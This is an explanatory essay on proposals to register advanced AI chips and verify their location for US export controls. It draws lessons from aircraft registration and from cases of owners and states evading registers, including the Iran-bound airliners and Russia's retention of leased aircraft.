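# Registering AI computing clusters and verifying where advanced chips are: what aircraft registration teaches

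## What does it mean to register an AI chip or verify where it is?

Chip registration and location verification are two ways a government could keep track of the processors that artificial intelligence (AI) runs on. A register would be an official list of chips, their owners and perhaps their locations. Location verification would test whether a chip is where its owner claims it is. The United States, which controls the export of the leading chips, has neither in general use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) still lists both among the measures the government could set up within about a year.

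An AI chip is a data-centre processor that developers use to train or run AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first used to draw images and suit AI because they do many simple calculations at once. A large model needs far more than one chip, so operators mount several in a server, stack servers in racks and join the racks with a fast network. This forms a cluster, in which all the chips can work on one task. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* describes a data centre in Jakarta with 32 racks of Nvidia's GB200 servers, or about 72 chips to a rack. It is small compared with the clusters of the biggest AI companies.

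An export control requires a seller to get a government's permission, usually a licence, before certain goods go abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs the controls on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, explains that since 2022 BIS has limited the access of China and some other countries to advanced chips made with American inputs and technology. The aim is to "prevent adversaries from developing and deploying advanced AI capabilities", according to *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University.

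Controls apply to chips largely because they are the part of AI that a customs officer can, in principle, stop. Anyone with a copy of a model can send it over a network, but chips have to be shipped physically. Few firms can make them, too. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* puts the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of the world's advanced semiconductors at more than 90 percent in 2023.

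American export rules cover exports, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, in which the goods stay in the same foreign country but pass to a different user or use. Diversion is the general term for a chip ending up in a place, or with a user, that its authorisation does not cover, so a chip can be diverted without being moved.

### From the chip designer to the data centre

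Sellers in China were asking around $300,000 in 2024 for a server with eight high-end Nvidia chips, according to Semafor's *China's underground AI chip market*. Nvidia designs the chips, a contract manufacturer makes them, and a server builder such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo mounts them in a machine. Some customers buy from the builder or directly from Nvidia. Otherwise the server goes to a distributor, of which only a few are large (TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics). Distributors sell to resellers, who sell to the final customer, and rarely deal with that customer themselves. Most resellers are small firms, and they are scattered over many countries.

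On this route, which Avellar and Grunewald describe, Nvidia is four sales away from the data centre. Each firm sells to the next buyer and has to take that buyer's word about the one after. TechRadar's *China somehow got its hands on advanced Nvidia chips, despite the sanctions* reports that Dell says it acts against a distributor or reseller if it "become[s] aware" of a breach. A builder like Dell normally learns of a breach only after someone else has found it.

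BIS has its own sources of information about the same journey. If the server leaves from the United States, the exporter must file the shipment's details electronically beforehand, and BIS can read the filing. If the sale needs a licence, BIS also holds an application that names the quantity and the end user. Carriers' tracking data, bills of lading and warehouse receipts document the shipment as far as the consignee, the party to whom the shipper sends the goods. BIS has the authority to review these records, though Avellar and Grunewald could not establish how systematically it does so.

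BIS's records do not follow a server past its declared delivery. They add up shipments over time but do not show what a site holds today, and the ordinary record-keeping rules do not require anyone to keep an inventory log. (Data centres that BIS has approved in advance as "validated end users" are an exception, and must keep such logs and report twice a year.) The seller usually loses track of the server once it reaches the reseller. If the consignee ships it on next month, nothing in the system records the change. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, makes the same point that officials have no reliable mechanism for knowing where chips are running.

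American agencies hold that "the law follows the goods", so a foreign reseller who diverts a server is liable under American rules. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and the server builder are liable for a later resale only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the goods. They must ask questions when a transaction shows warning signs, and they must not deliberately avoid finding out. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the duty in stronger terms, as a requirement on exporters to trace end users down the supply chain, but adds that enforcement gaps remain where intermediaries are involved. On either reading, the seller's duty is mostly to inquire before the sale. A seller who asked properly and got plausible answers has no general obligation to know where the server is a year later.

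### Which chip, whose, where, and for whom

Debates about "tracking chips" tend to conflate four questions: which chip is this, who owns it, where is it, and who is using it? A correct answer to one can leave the others unanswered.

Identifying a chip means telling it apart from others of the same model. Manufacturers give each chip a serial number, and advanced chips also contain a cryptographic key that can be used to prove their identity. The serial number is weaker evidence, because a label can be put on a different machine. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that men affiliated with Super Micro had dummy servers with serial-number stickers ready for inspectors after the real servers had gone to China.

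A server's owner can change by contract in an afternoon while the server keeps running in the same rack. The owner can also be hard to identify, because buyers who want to avoid controls make the purchase through shell companies.

The Jakarta cluster shows that a chip can be in one country while a company in another uses it. An Indonesian company operates the roughly 2,300 chips there, and INF Tech, a start-up from Shanghai, rented computing power from them over a network. A Wall Street Journal investigation, summarised by Tom's Hardware, found the chips in Indonesia, where they were supposed to be, so location checks would have found nothing wrong. This kind of remote access let a Chinese company legally use chips that it could not have imported.

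In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) objects that a chip's location does not show who is using it. A GPU in Singapore might be running cloud services for an American company, or it might be part of a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. He is right about this, but it is still useful to know that a chip meant for Singapore is in Shenzhen.

Avellar and Grunewald divide the field similarly, into end-location, end-user and end-use verification. End-use verification concerns what the computing power is for, which matters because a legitimate customer can still run a prohibited project.

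### Records, checks and restrictions

Three kinds of tool are on offer, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

A chip register would record who is supposed to own each chip and where it is supposed to be, which nobody can currently look up in one place. IAPS suggests that it might hold a unique identifier (such as the serial number), the name of the company that bought the chip, and the site or country of deployment. Someone would have to enter these facts and keep them current, and each entry would be only as accurate as the information the owner supplies.

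Location verification tests a claim about where a chip is. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as the ability to test claims about AI systems, and lists the location of chips among the problems that still need technical work. An inspector can visit the data centre and read serial numbers, or direct an employee with a camera through the aisles. Avellar and Grunewald also propose random return requests, in which BIS would pick a serial number and give the owner a short deadline, for example 24 to 48 hours, to ship that chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate. The method that has drawn the most attention is electronic. It times a chip's replies to a trusted server at a known place, since a signal takes longer to travel a longer distance. This works only once the chip is switched on and connected, so diversion in transit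 would go undetected until the chip came online or failed to do so.

A geographic restriction is a rule about where a chip may be or may work. It is usually a condition in a licence, and the authorities enforce it with fines and prosecutions. A device can also enforce it. IAPS describes "region locking", under which a chip would stop working or lose some performance if it could not confirm that it was in a permitted place. Printer cartridges already behave like this when their region does not match the printer's.

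The difference between checking a chip's location and restricting its use matters politically, because people who hear "location verification" often imagine a remote off switch. Supporters of the Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress that would require some means of location verification on exported chips, are careful to separate the two. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, says the software would only confirm a chip's approximate region. The two functions are separate in design, but a region lock would need a reliable location check, and IAPS itself lists remote shutdown among the things regulators might later do with the information.

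The tools also depend on one another. An inspector without a list of the chips that should be in a data centre can count machines but can hardly tell which ones are missing. CSET therefore recommends that one body be responsible for knowing the intended location of each chip, "even if the chip changes hands multiple times", and for verifying that location. This is in effect a register combined with checks. Without checks, a register would record only what owners declare, and enforcing a restriction would depend on tip-offs, investigations and luck, as enforcement of the present export rules largely does.

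### How much a location check has to prove

A location check can support one of three claims: that the chip is at a stated site, that it is in a permitted country, or that it is not in a forbidden one. Suppose an export licence names a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. If the owner moves the chip to Kuala Lumpur, it has left the site but is still in the permitted country. If the owner moves it to Jakarta, it has also left the permitted country but is not in a forbidden one. Only a move to China, or to another forbidden destination, makes all three claims false. If the owner sells the chip without moving it to a buyer the licence does not cover, all three claims remain true, but the chip counts as diverted.

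American rules and proposals have used each version. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text of the Act that a House committee passed in March 2026. That text allows for audits at the end user's "approved destination", which is a claim about a site. It also sets the goal of detecting chips in "destinations of concern", which is the forbidden-country claim. In early 2025, BIS used a permitted-country test when it made one type of authorisation depend on the applicant's ability to verify that chips had not left the intended destination country (rebuilding.tech, *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*). By May of that year, BIS had rescinded the wider framework that included this test (Morrison Foerster, *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*).

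The claims need very different levels of precision. Confirming the site in Johor requires distinguishing one building from its neighbours. Confirming that the server is in Malaysia requires accuracy to within the distance to the Singapore border, which is a few kilometres at Johor. Confirming that the server is not in China allows an error of more than a thousand kilometres.

IAPS works through an example using published signal times between data centres, not measurements from actual chips. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a signal takes *T* milliseconds to travel one way between a chip and a server, the chip is at most 200 × *T* kilometres from the server. In the example, a signal from a chip in Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds to reach a server in Osaka, so the chip must be within 933 kilometres of Osaka. Tokyo is only about 400 kilometres away,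 so the circle is more than twice as wide as it needs to be, but it includes no part of China and the forbidden-country claim holds. The same measurement doesn't quite establish the permitted-country claim, because the circle also includes Seoul, Busan and part of North Korea. IAPS dismisses North Korea as implausible because it has so little connection to the internet.

A fast reply rules out distant places, but a slow one proves very little. In IAPS's example of a chip in Shanghai, the signal takes 24.24 milliseconds and the circle grows to 4,848 kilometres, which includes China and the whole of Japan. A chip in its declared location could produce the same figure if its connection were congested. The verifier therefore learns only that it cannot rule out China and that somebody should investigate.

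The margin for error in verifying a chip's location depends on how far the chip is from the countries of most concern. IAPS expects that a handful of timing servers would be enough for each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, because those regions are far from such countries. There is much less room for error in Gdansk, which is about 100 kilometres from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. Verifying that a chip is at a particular site is harder still. The best timing methods that IAPS cites have a median error of just under 10 kilometres, even with excellent server coverage, so an inspector or a camera is more dependable for now.

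Aircraft are a useful comparison because states have had to answer the same questions about them for decades. Like advanced chips, they are valuable, move across borders, carry serial numbers and are made by few firms. But an airliner is large, needs a runway and can hardly arrive anywhere unseen, whereas chips are far more numerous and are used indoors. Semafor recounts the case of a student who took six of them through Singapore customs for $600.

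## How does aircraft registration work?

An aircraft register is a national list of identified aircraft and their owners. Each entry makes one state answerable for one aircraft wherever it flies, but does not show where the aircraft is today. The rules date from December 1944, when governments meeting in Chicago agreed the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1953). This Chicago Convention also created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets common standards for its member states. The convention covers only civil aircraft, not those in military, customs or police service.

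Articles 17 to 21 of the Chicago Convention set out most of the registration system. Under Article 17, an aircraft has the nationality of the state where it is registered, regardless of who owns or flies it. Under Article 18, an aircraft can move from one state's register to another's but cannot be validly registered in two states at once. Article 19 lets each state decide who may register and on what terms, and Article 20 requires aircraft on international flights to display their nationality and registration marks. Under Article 21, a state must provide the registration and ownership details of any particular aircraft on its register when another member state or ICAO asks.

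The last of these duties is limited. A government has to know which aircraft it is asking about, and the regular reports that states owe ICAO on ownership and control need only include "such pertinent data as can be made available". A state that has never found out who owns or controls a company therefore has little to report. Article 18 makes a second registration invalid, but ICAO cannot stop a state from registering an aircraft that is already on another register.

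### Serial numbers, marks and addresses

An airliner has several identifiers, but only the serial number assigned by its manufacturer stays the same for life. The state of registry, the country on whose register the aircraft is entered, assigns a registration mark, which is painted on the outside and changes when the aircraft moves to another register. The mark begins with a nationality prefix. ICAO requires each state to choose its prefix from the radio call signs that the International Telecommunication Union has allocated to it.

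The Bermuda Civil Aviation Authority's (BCAA's) *Bermuda Aircraft Registry* (2026) lists aircraft with Russian operators. One entry is an Airbus A321-211 operated by Aeroflot, with the mark VQ-BTT, serial number 8363 and a registration certificate dated 24 July 2018. The entry also gives a second mark, RA-73166, which BCAA understands Russia to have assigned in breach of the convention. Because the two marks are unrelated, anyone comparing Bermuda's register with Russia's could match the entries by serial number.

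Annex 7 to the convention sets the standards for marks. According to Casper's summary, *Convention On International Civil Aviation Annex 7*, an aircraft must carry its registration certificate at all times and have a plate with its marks at the main entrance. The plate must be fireproof so that it can survive a crash. Duncan Aviation, a maintenance company, warns American owners that they don't need this plate in the United States but could be fined if an inspector in Europe finds the aircraft without it.

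The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Identification and Registration Marking* requires a fireproof plate showing the serial number, which only the manufacturer may attach. Some registries also check the plates against the paperwork. The Philippine aviation authority's *Documentary Checklist for Original Certificate of Registration* (2023) calls for colour photographs of the aircraft with its new mark, the registration plate, and the data plates of the aircraft, engine and propeller. An applicant who did not buy from the last registered owner must also provide the ownership history back to the first owner. A forger would therefore have to make the metal plates match a chain of old documents.

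The third identifier is a 24-bit electronic address that the aircraft's transponder, the radio unit that reports its identity, sends out. There are about 16.8 million possible addresses. ICAO allots blocks of them to states, and the state of registry assigns one to each aircraft. A radar operator can therefore match a signal to a register entry without seeing the aircraft. When the registration mark changes, the address normally changes too, and technicians reprogram the transponder.

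### What an aircraft cannot do without registration

Registration matters mainly because other permissions depend on it. Under the Chicago Convention, an aircraft on an international flight must carry a certificate of airworthiness, which the state where it is registered issues or accepts as valid. The crew's licences and the permission to use the radio in foreign airspace come from the same state. Other countries must recognise the airworthiness certificate and the licences if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. They may also inspect the papers whenever a foreign aircraft lands or departs. Without a valid registration, an owner has no state to provide these documents.

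National law mostly governs domestic flights. In the United States, federal law (as published on govinfo) lets a person operate an aircraft only if it is registered, with a few exceptions such as military aircraft. But a government that wants an aircraft to keep flying within its borders can write its rules to allow it, so the international sanction is strongest on flights that cross borders.

Insurance and maintenance are linked to registration less directly, mostly through contracts. Insurers and lessors commonly require valid certificates, and a repair shop's work must meet the standards of the state that issued them. Fortune (2022) describes Bermuda's authority as essential to ensuring that the aircraft on its register in Russia were insured and maintained. In March 2022, after sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine had disrupted its inspections, the authority announced that it was "unable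 to confidently approve these aircraft as being airworthy". It suspended their airworthiness certificates, and with them their permission to fly. The Royal Gazette's *Aircraft registry being rebuilt after losing 85% of revenue* reports that the authority removed aircraft from the register only when the owners asked.

### The separate register of loans and leases

A bank that lends money against an airliner needs to know whether anyone else already has a claim on it. National registers were not designed for checking such claims across borders, so the Cape Town Convention of 2001 set up an International Registry of financial interests in aircraft, such as a lender's security or a lessor's rights under a lease. UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute in Rome that works on private law, sets out the detailed rules in its *Protocol to the Convention on International Interests in Mobile Equipment*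 (2006), usually called the Aircraft Protocol.

The protocol identifies an airframe by its manufacturer, model and serial number. People search the registry by these same details, so they can still find a lender's claim after the aircraft changes country and gets a new registration mark. Jet engines with at least 1,750 pounds of thrust have their own entries because airlines move engines between aircraft. Under the protocol, installing an engine on someone else's aircraft does not change who owns the engine. The protocol covers airframes that can carry at least eight people, including crew, or more than 2,750 kilograms of goods.

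The priority rule gives creditors a strong reason to keep the entries correct. Suppose a bank lends $40 million against an airliner and forgets to register its interest. The airline then sells the aircraft, and the buyer registers the sale. The buyer takes the aircraft free of the bank's claim, even if the buyer knew about the loan. If the bank had registered first, the buyer would have taken the aircraft subject to that claim. A bank that registers but mistypes the serial number risks much the same result, because a search for the correct number may not find its entry.

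A creditor must also be able to get the aircraft back. Under the protocol, a debtor can sign an "irrevocable de-registration and export request authorisation", which the national registry records. If the debtor defaults, only the creditor named in the document, or someone the creditor designates, can use it to have the aircraft taken off the register and sent abroad. The debtor cannot withdraw the authorisation without the creditor's written consent. Before using it, the creditor must get the consent of anyone with a higher-ranking registered claim, and aviation safety law still applies.

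This power works only if the state of registry cancels the entry and the authorities where the aircraft is parked let it leave. The article on these authorisations applies only in states that have opted into it. Other optional provisions give the authorities five working days to act once the creditor is entitled to the remedy.

Lessors care a lot about which country keeps the register. Thomas Dunstan, director-general of the Bermuda Civil Aviation Authority (BCAA), told The Royal Gazette that leasing companies preferred to register aircraft outside Russia mainly because of the laws on repossession after a default. Good records also protect an aircraft's value. According to Mondaq, a lessor whose aircraft is under Bermuda's oversight gets it back with a complete maintenance history in English.

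### A citizenship test and an open register

Eligibility for the American register depends first on the owner's nationality. Under the statute in CounselStack's *Registration requirements*, an aircraft can be registered if it is not on a foreign register and its owner is a US citizen or a foreigner with permanent residence. A non-citizen corporation can also qualify if it is organised and doing business under American law, but the aircraft must then be based and primarily used in the United States. This condition is unusual because it depends on where the aircraft actually is.

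Foreign owners can meet the citizenship test through an owner trust. The owner transfers legal title to an American trustee, often a bank, which registers the aircraft in its own name. The foreign owner keeps the economic benefit as the trust's beneficiary. The beneficiary, or an airline that leases the aircraft, then flies it. Lessors and lenders use owner trusts for ordinary reasons, and the Aircraft Protocol expressly allows trustees to register interests. But because the register lists the trustee's name, a trust can also conceal the owner.

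Bermuda, a British territory, runs an open register, one that accepts owners with few other ties to the territory. According to BCAA's *Register With Us*, citizens and companies from the Commonwealth and the European Economic Area can register aircraft there, subject to conditions on where the companies have their offices. Anyone else may be able to qualify by setting up a company in Bermuda. So a foreign owner can get onto either register by creating a legal entity, a trust in one case and a company in the other.

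An open registry can still check who owns an aircraft. In *How to Register*, BCAA asks a company to identify its directors, shareholders and beneficiaries and to describe its ownership structure. It also asks for the bill of sale or the lease, and for proof that the aircraft is no longer on its previous register. BCAA checks applicants under anti-money-laundering rules, though how thoroughly it does so depends on its own assessment of the risk.

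An open register is also a business. According to The Royal Gazette, Bermuda's register had 900 aircraft in January 2020, and Russian operators were using about 740 in March 2022, most of them owned by Irish leasing companies. By May 2023, BCAA's revenue had fallen by about 85 percent. A register that depends this heavily on one group of customers can lose much of its revenue by acting against them, so it is notable that BCAA suspended the certificates at all.

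### Splitting the oversight between two states

Bermuda could hardly supervise hundreds of airliners in Russia on its own. BCAA had 27 employees, according to its *2024/25 Annual Report*, and it hires outside inspectors. Article 83 bis, an amendment to the Chicago Convention that came into force in 1997, lets the state of registry transfer some or all of its safety duties when an airline leases an aircraft from abroad. The duties pass to the state where the airline has its main place of business, and they cover the rules of the air, radio licences, crew licences and airworthiness. The aircraft keeps its registration, but the state of registry is no longer responsible for the duties it has transferred.

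Inspectors in third countries need to know which state is now responsible for which duties. Vaugeois (2026), in *Article 83 bis and the Registration of Aeronautical Agreements*, explains that the transfer binds other member states only once the two governments have registered the agreement with ICAO and it is public, or once they have notified those states directly. An aeroplane under such an agreement must carry a certified summary of it. ICAO's public database holds more than 5,500 registered aviation agreements of all kinds, and 182 states have joined the protocol that introduced Article 83 bis.

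Bermuda had an agreement with Russia from 2001 until its suspension in 2022, and BCAA (2025) reports that it covered more than 700 commercial aircraft. Bermuda now has agreements with Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. It generally keeps the airworthiness work, with help from the inspection company Bureau Veritas, and hands over supervision of flight operations to the other country. An ICAO manual reports that audits elsewhere found many agreements that did not meet the article's requirements, and that most participating states had not changed their national rules to allow for the transfers.

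### One airliner from factory to scrapyard

Suppose Airbus builds an A321, an Irish leasing company buys it with a bank loan, and an airline in Kazakhstan rents it. Airbus assigns the serial number and attaches the identification plate. The engine maker does the same for each engine. At this point the only records are the manufacturers' own.

The Irish company qualifies for Bermuda's register as a European business. It sends BCAA the bill of sale, its corporate papers and a document confirming that the aircraft is on no other register. BCAA enters the owner, type, serial number and new mark in the register, and issues the certificates of registration and airworthiness. Meanwhile, the parties record the sale and the bank's interest in the International Registry, with separate entries for the engines. If the protocol's optional article applies, the leasing company also signs a deregistration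 authorisation in the bank's favour, which BCAA records.

The aircraft then goes to Kazakhstan but keeps its registration mark. The lessor's interest under the lease is recorded in the International Registry. Bermuda and Kazakhstan add the aircraft to their Article 83 bis agreement and register the details with ICAO. Kazakh officials supervise the flying, while BCAA continues to oversee airworthiness. For certain purposes, the Aircraft Protocol treats the airframe as located in its state of registry, so it can legally be in Bermuda while it is physically in Almaty.

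After eight years the lease ends and no new customer is ready. Some registries offer a temporary place for such aircraft. BCAA (2025) advertises storage for those between owners or operators, and Cayman Compass counted 50 aircraft "in transition" on the Cayman Islands register in 2025. An airline in the Philippines eventually takes the A321 and wants it on the local register. BCAA cancels the Bermudian entry and confirms the deregistration. CAAP collects the old certificates and the photographs, enters the aircraft in its register and issues a Philippine mark. The transponder gets a new address, but the serial number Airbus assigned stays the same, so a search by serial number will still find the bank's claim.

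When the aircraft is too old to be worth repairing, the owner has it dismantled and reports this to the Philippine authority, which cancels the registration. The authority depends on the owner to report the dismantling, and a cancellation does not by itself prove that an aircraft is gone. BCAA's annual report describes leasing companies collecting insurance money after the sanctions on Russia and deregistering their aircraft, even though those aircraft could still fly. In this case the airframe has been scrapped, but its engines may be usable for years on other aircraft, under their own serial numbers. The registered sale of the airframe has no expiry date under the protocol, so it can stay in the International Registry long after the airframe is gone.

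## How have owners and states got round aircraft registers?

Owners and states can usually get round aircraft registers without forging a serial-number plate. Some owners hide their identities behind companies and trusts that the rules allow. Others put an airliner on a foreign register just long enough to fly it to a country under sanctions. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia kept airliners that its carriers had leased from abroad and gave Russian registration marks to aircraft already on Bermuda's register.

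### Owners whose names are not on the register

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the American aircraft register in *FAA Needs to Better Prevent, Detect, and Respond to Fraud and Abuse* (2020). The register is the largest in the world, with about 300,000 civil aircraft, and the review mostly covered 2010 to 2018. GAO went through more than 1,200 reports and publications and picked six cases to study closely. It also compared the register with postal records, accident reports and US sanctions lists. GAO chose the six cases to illustrate weaknesses, so they don't show how common fraud is.

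GAO's main finding was that FAA staff checked whether an application was complete but not whether it was true. Applicants signed a statement that they were US citizens or otherwise eligible, and attached evidence of ownership such as a bill of sale. Staff looked for gaps and contradictions in these papers. They did not ask for a date of birth, a driver's licence or a company's tax number, so they had little to check an identity against. FAA officials told GAO that the law requires them to register eligible aircraft but not to verify what applicants write, and that they lacked the tools and money to do so. Registration cost $5 for three years, a fee unchanged since 1964. The roughly 71,000 applications a year would therefore bring in about $355,000.

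One applicant registered an aircraft to a limited liability company whose two members were "John Doe" and a man whose stolen identity the applicant was using. The registration stood for about a year, until federal agents looking into aircraft abroad contacted the identity theft victim, who had never owned an aircraft. In another case, an aircraft broker filed forged bills of sale with the FAA and pledged 22 aircraft he did not own as collateral in a bank fraud. The bank discovered the scheme more than a year later. One of the real owners could not fly for two years because the FAA listed the broker as the owner of his aircraft.

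Much of the concealment that GAO describes was legal, unlike the use of stolen names. In 2018, the register included 54,549 aircraft owned by LLCs and about 3,300 in the "noncitizen trusts" described earlier, in which an American trustee holds title for a foreign owner. About 4,200 belonged to companies that used voting trusts, in which shareholders give their votes to American trustees so that the company counts as American. GAO also identified about 2,300 aircraft registered to likely shell companies. Some aircraft fall into more than one of these groups.

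A bank acting as trustee registered one such aircraft in 2010. The trust agreement named the party behind the trust as a British Virgin Islands company with a post office box in Switzerland as its address. The company's two signatories signed illegibly and did not print their names. Its real owner was a wealthy foreigner, who gave up the aircraft in 2019 under a forfeiture agreement with the US Justice Department that involved no finding of wrongdoing. American banks must find out who is behind a corporate client, but most of the lawyers and trust companies that do the same work do not have to. The FAA received some of the names in trust papers but stored them as scanned images, so nobody could search the whole register for a particular person.

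GAO found six aircraft whose owners had come under Venezuela-related sanctions. The FAA did not check its register against the sanctions lists but relied on the Treasury to notify it. It said it had no power to refuse or cancel a registration solely because the owner was under sanctions. One LLC obtained a dealer's certificate after it was sanctioned and held it for a year, because the warning in the aircraft records did not carry over to the dealer records.

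GAO's review is good evidence that the FAA could not tell honest applications from dishonest ones, but it gives only a weak indication of how many were dishonest. About 17,000 registrations had at least one of five warning signs, such as a trust or the address of an agent who accepts legal papers for companies, but about 90 percent of those had only one. When GAO looked at 20 of the registrations in detail, it found further concerns only in the sanctions cases.

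### Slow reform and one sudden grounding

GAO made 15 recommendations, and the FAA agreed with all of them. GAO's *Aircraft Registrations* (2024) reports that 12 were still open in April 2024. GAO's list of the recommendations, with FAA replies up to December 2025, shows 11 not fully carried out. The FAA has assessed its fraud risks, written a strategy and made its files searchable. It has not yet made the changes that would affect applicants most: collecting identity details, recording everyone who owns more than 25 percent of an aircraft, verifying eligibility and charging enough to pay for the checks. An online system introduced in December 2022 uses an outside service to check applicants, but as of early 2023 it permanently saved only an individual's name, address and statement of citizenship. In May 2024 Congress ordered the FAA to act on the recommendations. In December 2025 the FAA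 said it was still considering the necessary rule.

Other changes have made owners harder to find. AIN's *FAA Implements Rule To Protect Aircraft Owners' Registration Information* (2025) reports that since March 2025 owners have been able to ask the FAA to remove their names and addresses from its public website. The FAA still has the details, so this mainly affects journalists, buyers and other outsiders. A Treasury decision in August 2026 matters more for investigators. The department stopped requiring American companies to report who ultimately owns them, according to its *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for Millions of Small Business* (2026). It also said it would delete what they had already reported. Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners, according to ch-aviation, an aviation news service.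 An investigator who finds an LLC on the aircraft register will have one less place to look up the person behind it, unless state attorneys general succeed in challenging the rule. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* notes that a win could restore the duty for domestic companies.

The FAA can act abruptly when it does find a problem. In January 2026, it told Southern Aircraft Consultancy Inc. (SACI), a trustee, that all its registration certificates were invalid because the company had not met the citizenship requirements when it applied (FAA, 2026). The decision immediately grounded every aircraft registered to SACI. AIN's *FAA Grounds 800 Aircraft Due to Invalid Registrations under Trustee SACI* (2026) puts the number at about 800, of which only 52 were turboprops, business jets or turbine helicopters. ch-aviation reports over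 600.

SACI was based in the United Kingdom and, according to BlueSky Business Aviation News (2026), had been in the business for more than 20 years. British authorities warned owners that flying without a valid certificate might also void their insurance. An American company, Valiair, then bought the trust, and the FAA began issuing temporary certificates so that the aircraft could fly again.

In the SACI case, hundreds of registrations depended on one company's statement about itself, though the aircraft themselves were never in doubt. A single proper check of that company would have covered every registration, so a register with too few staff to check everyone has reason to check intermediaries first. Because the check came late, some owners who had done nothing wrong suddenly could not fly.

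### Short stays on a register, on the way to Iran

Sanctions have made it difficult for Iranian airlines to buy modern aircraft. Some have had to keep flying airliners that Iran acquired before the 1979 revolution, according to Key.Aero, an aviation news site. Iranian airlines therefore have reason to go to some trouble to get second-hand long-haul jets.

Turkish Airlines retired four Airbus A340-300s in late 2018 and early 2019. According to Scramble's *Four ex Turkish Airlines Airbus A340s disappear to ... Iran*, the aircraft flew to Johannesburg for storage in spring 2019 and went on the register of Guernsey, a British Crown dependency, on behalf of the Hong Kong company AVRO Global Limited. They stayed there for more than three years. On 23 December 2022 all four took off at almost the same time, now with registration marks from Burkina Faso. Their declared destination was Uzbekistan,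 but they landed in Iran. Six days later, Key.Aero reports, a spokesman for Iran's civil aviation authority confirmed that an Iranian airline had bought them, but did not name it.

Two more A340s took a similar route in early 2024. They left Lithuania with Gambian marks, which begin with C5, and flight plans for destinations further east in Asia. Both disappeared from tracking over Iran. In April, a photographer at Tehran's main airport took a picture of one with an Iranian mark, EP-MMH. motolko.help's *A «Lithuanian» Airbus appeared in Iran* (2024) identified it as the former C5-MIC by its serial number, 933.

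The five Boeing 777s that reached Iran in July 2025 are better documented, because the scandal led to criminal cases. They had belonged to Singapore Airlines, which transferred them to its Thai subsidiary NokScoot in 2019. When NokScoot collapsed during the pandemic, Singapore Airlines took them back and deregistered them. According to the Kenyan newspaper Nation, they were then parked in Lanzhou, in western China, where a little-known company called UDAAN Aviation acquired them. UDAAN asked Madagascar's civil aviation authority for certificates so that it could fly the aircraft to a maintenance centre in Nairobi. On 17 January 2025 the authority provisionally registered all five for three months.

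The registrations expired on 17 April. On 15 July, as ch-aviation reports, the aircraft flew from Siem Reap in Cambodia to Iran.

IntelliNews' *Iran acquires Boeing jets through Madagascar paper trail amid sanctions* (2025) reports that Madagascar's aviation authority admitted issuing the January certificate but said that it had issued nothing after April and that the aircraft must have flown on forged or expired papers. According to Newsaero's *Five Boeing 777s Transferred to Iran* (2025), the authority announced a criminal complaint against UDAAN for forgery on 25 July. The president dismissed the transport minister, who, according to a Malagasy newspaper, had approved the registrations without consulting the president or the prime minister. Prosecutors later charged executives of the aviation authority, among others. ch-aviation reports that the case involved 33 people and companies, with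 22 people in detention and nine suspects still at large. TRT Afrika reports that in October the justice ministry asked Interpol to help find a businessman whom one suspect had linked to the project. These are accusations, and the courts have not yet established who knew what.

Even if every certificate issued in January was genuine, the arrangement had an obvious gap. A provisional registration is meant for one purpose, in this case a flight to Nairobi, but the authority could not make the aircraft go there. When the three months ran out, the aircraft had no valid registration, so no state was responsible for asking where they were. Officials at the departure airport were best placed to stop them, and could inspect the papers but had no duty to. If someone in Siem Reap had checked the dates on the certificates, they could have prevented the flight, or at least made it impossible without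 forged papers.

The A340 case showed the same dependence on other countries' officials. Guernsey could refuse to keep an aircraft on its register if it disliked the owner, but it had no authority over the aircraft once it moved to another register. Control then depended on whether the new state of registry cared where the aircraft went, and a state with little aviation business and few inspectors may not. False ship registrations work in much the same way, except that some of the registries do not exist.

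If one route is closed, smugglers may move to another. The Middle East Forum's *Malawi Is the New African Gateway for Iranian Aviation Smuggling* claims that front companies began to register Iran-bound Airbuses in Malawi within months of the arrests in Madagascar. The Forum is an advocacy group hostile to the Iranian government and its claim needs confirmation, but smugglers have probably at least tried to switch registers.

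### Russia keeps the leased airliners

Iran's buyers needed a foreign register to get their aircraft home, but Russian airlines were already flying hundreds of airliners owned by foreign leasing companies when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Many of these were on Bermuda's register. Lessors treated the invasion as a default under their leases and demanded the aircraft back. Russia's government then banned their return with an order known as Resolution 311, according to EGA Legal's *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims [2025] EWHC 1430*.

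The lessors had good paperwork, but an authorisation to export an aircraft is of little use when the government that controls the airport forbids the export. Bermuda's register named the owners, and the system of recorded interests and deregistration authorisations described earlier exists for this kind of default. In March 2022 Bermuda used its power as the state of registry to suspend the airworthiness certificates. Russia responded by entering aircraft on its own register while they were still on Bermuda's, which broke the rule against two registrations. The Russian entries only had to satisfy Russian officials, because the airlines could go on using the aircraft inside Russia. 4 Pump Court (2025), a barristers' chambers in London, wrote in June 2025 that most of the aircraft in the main insurance case were still in Russia and carrying passengers.

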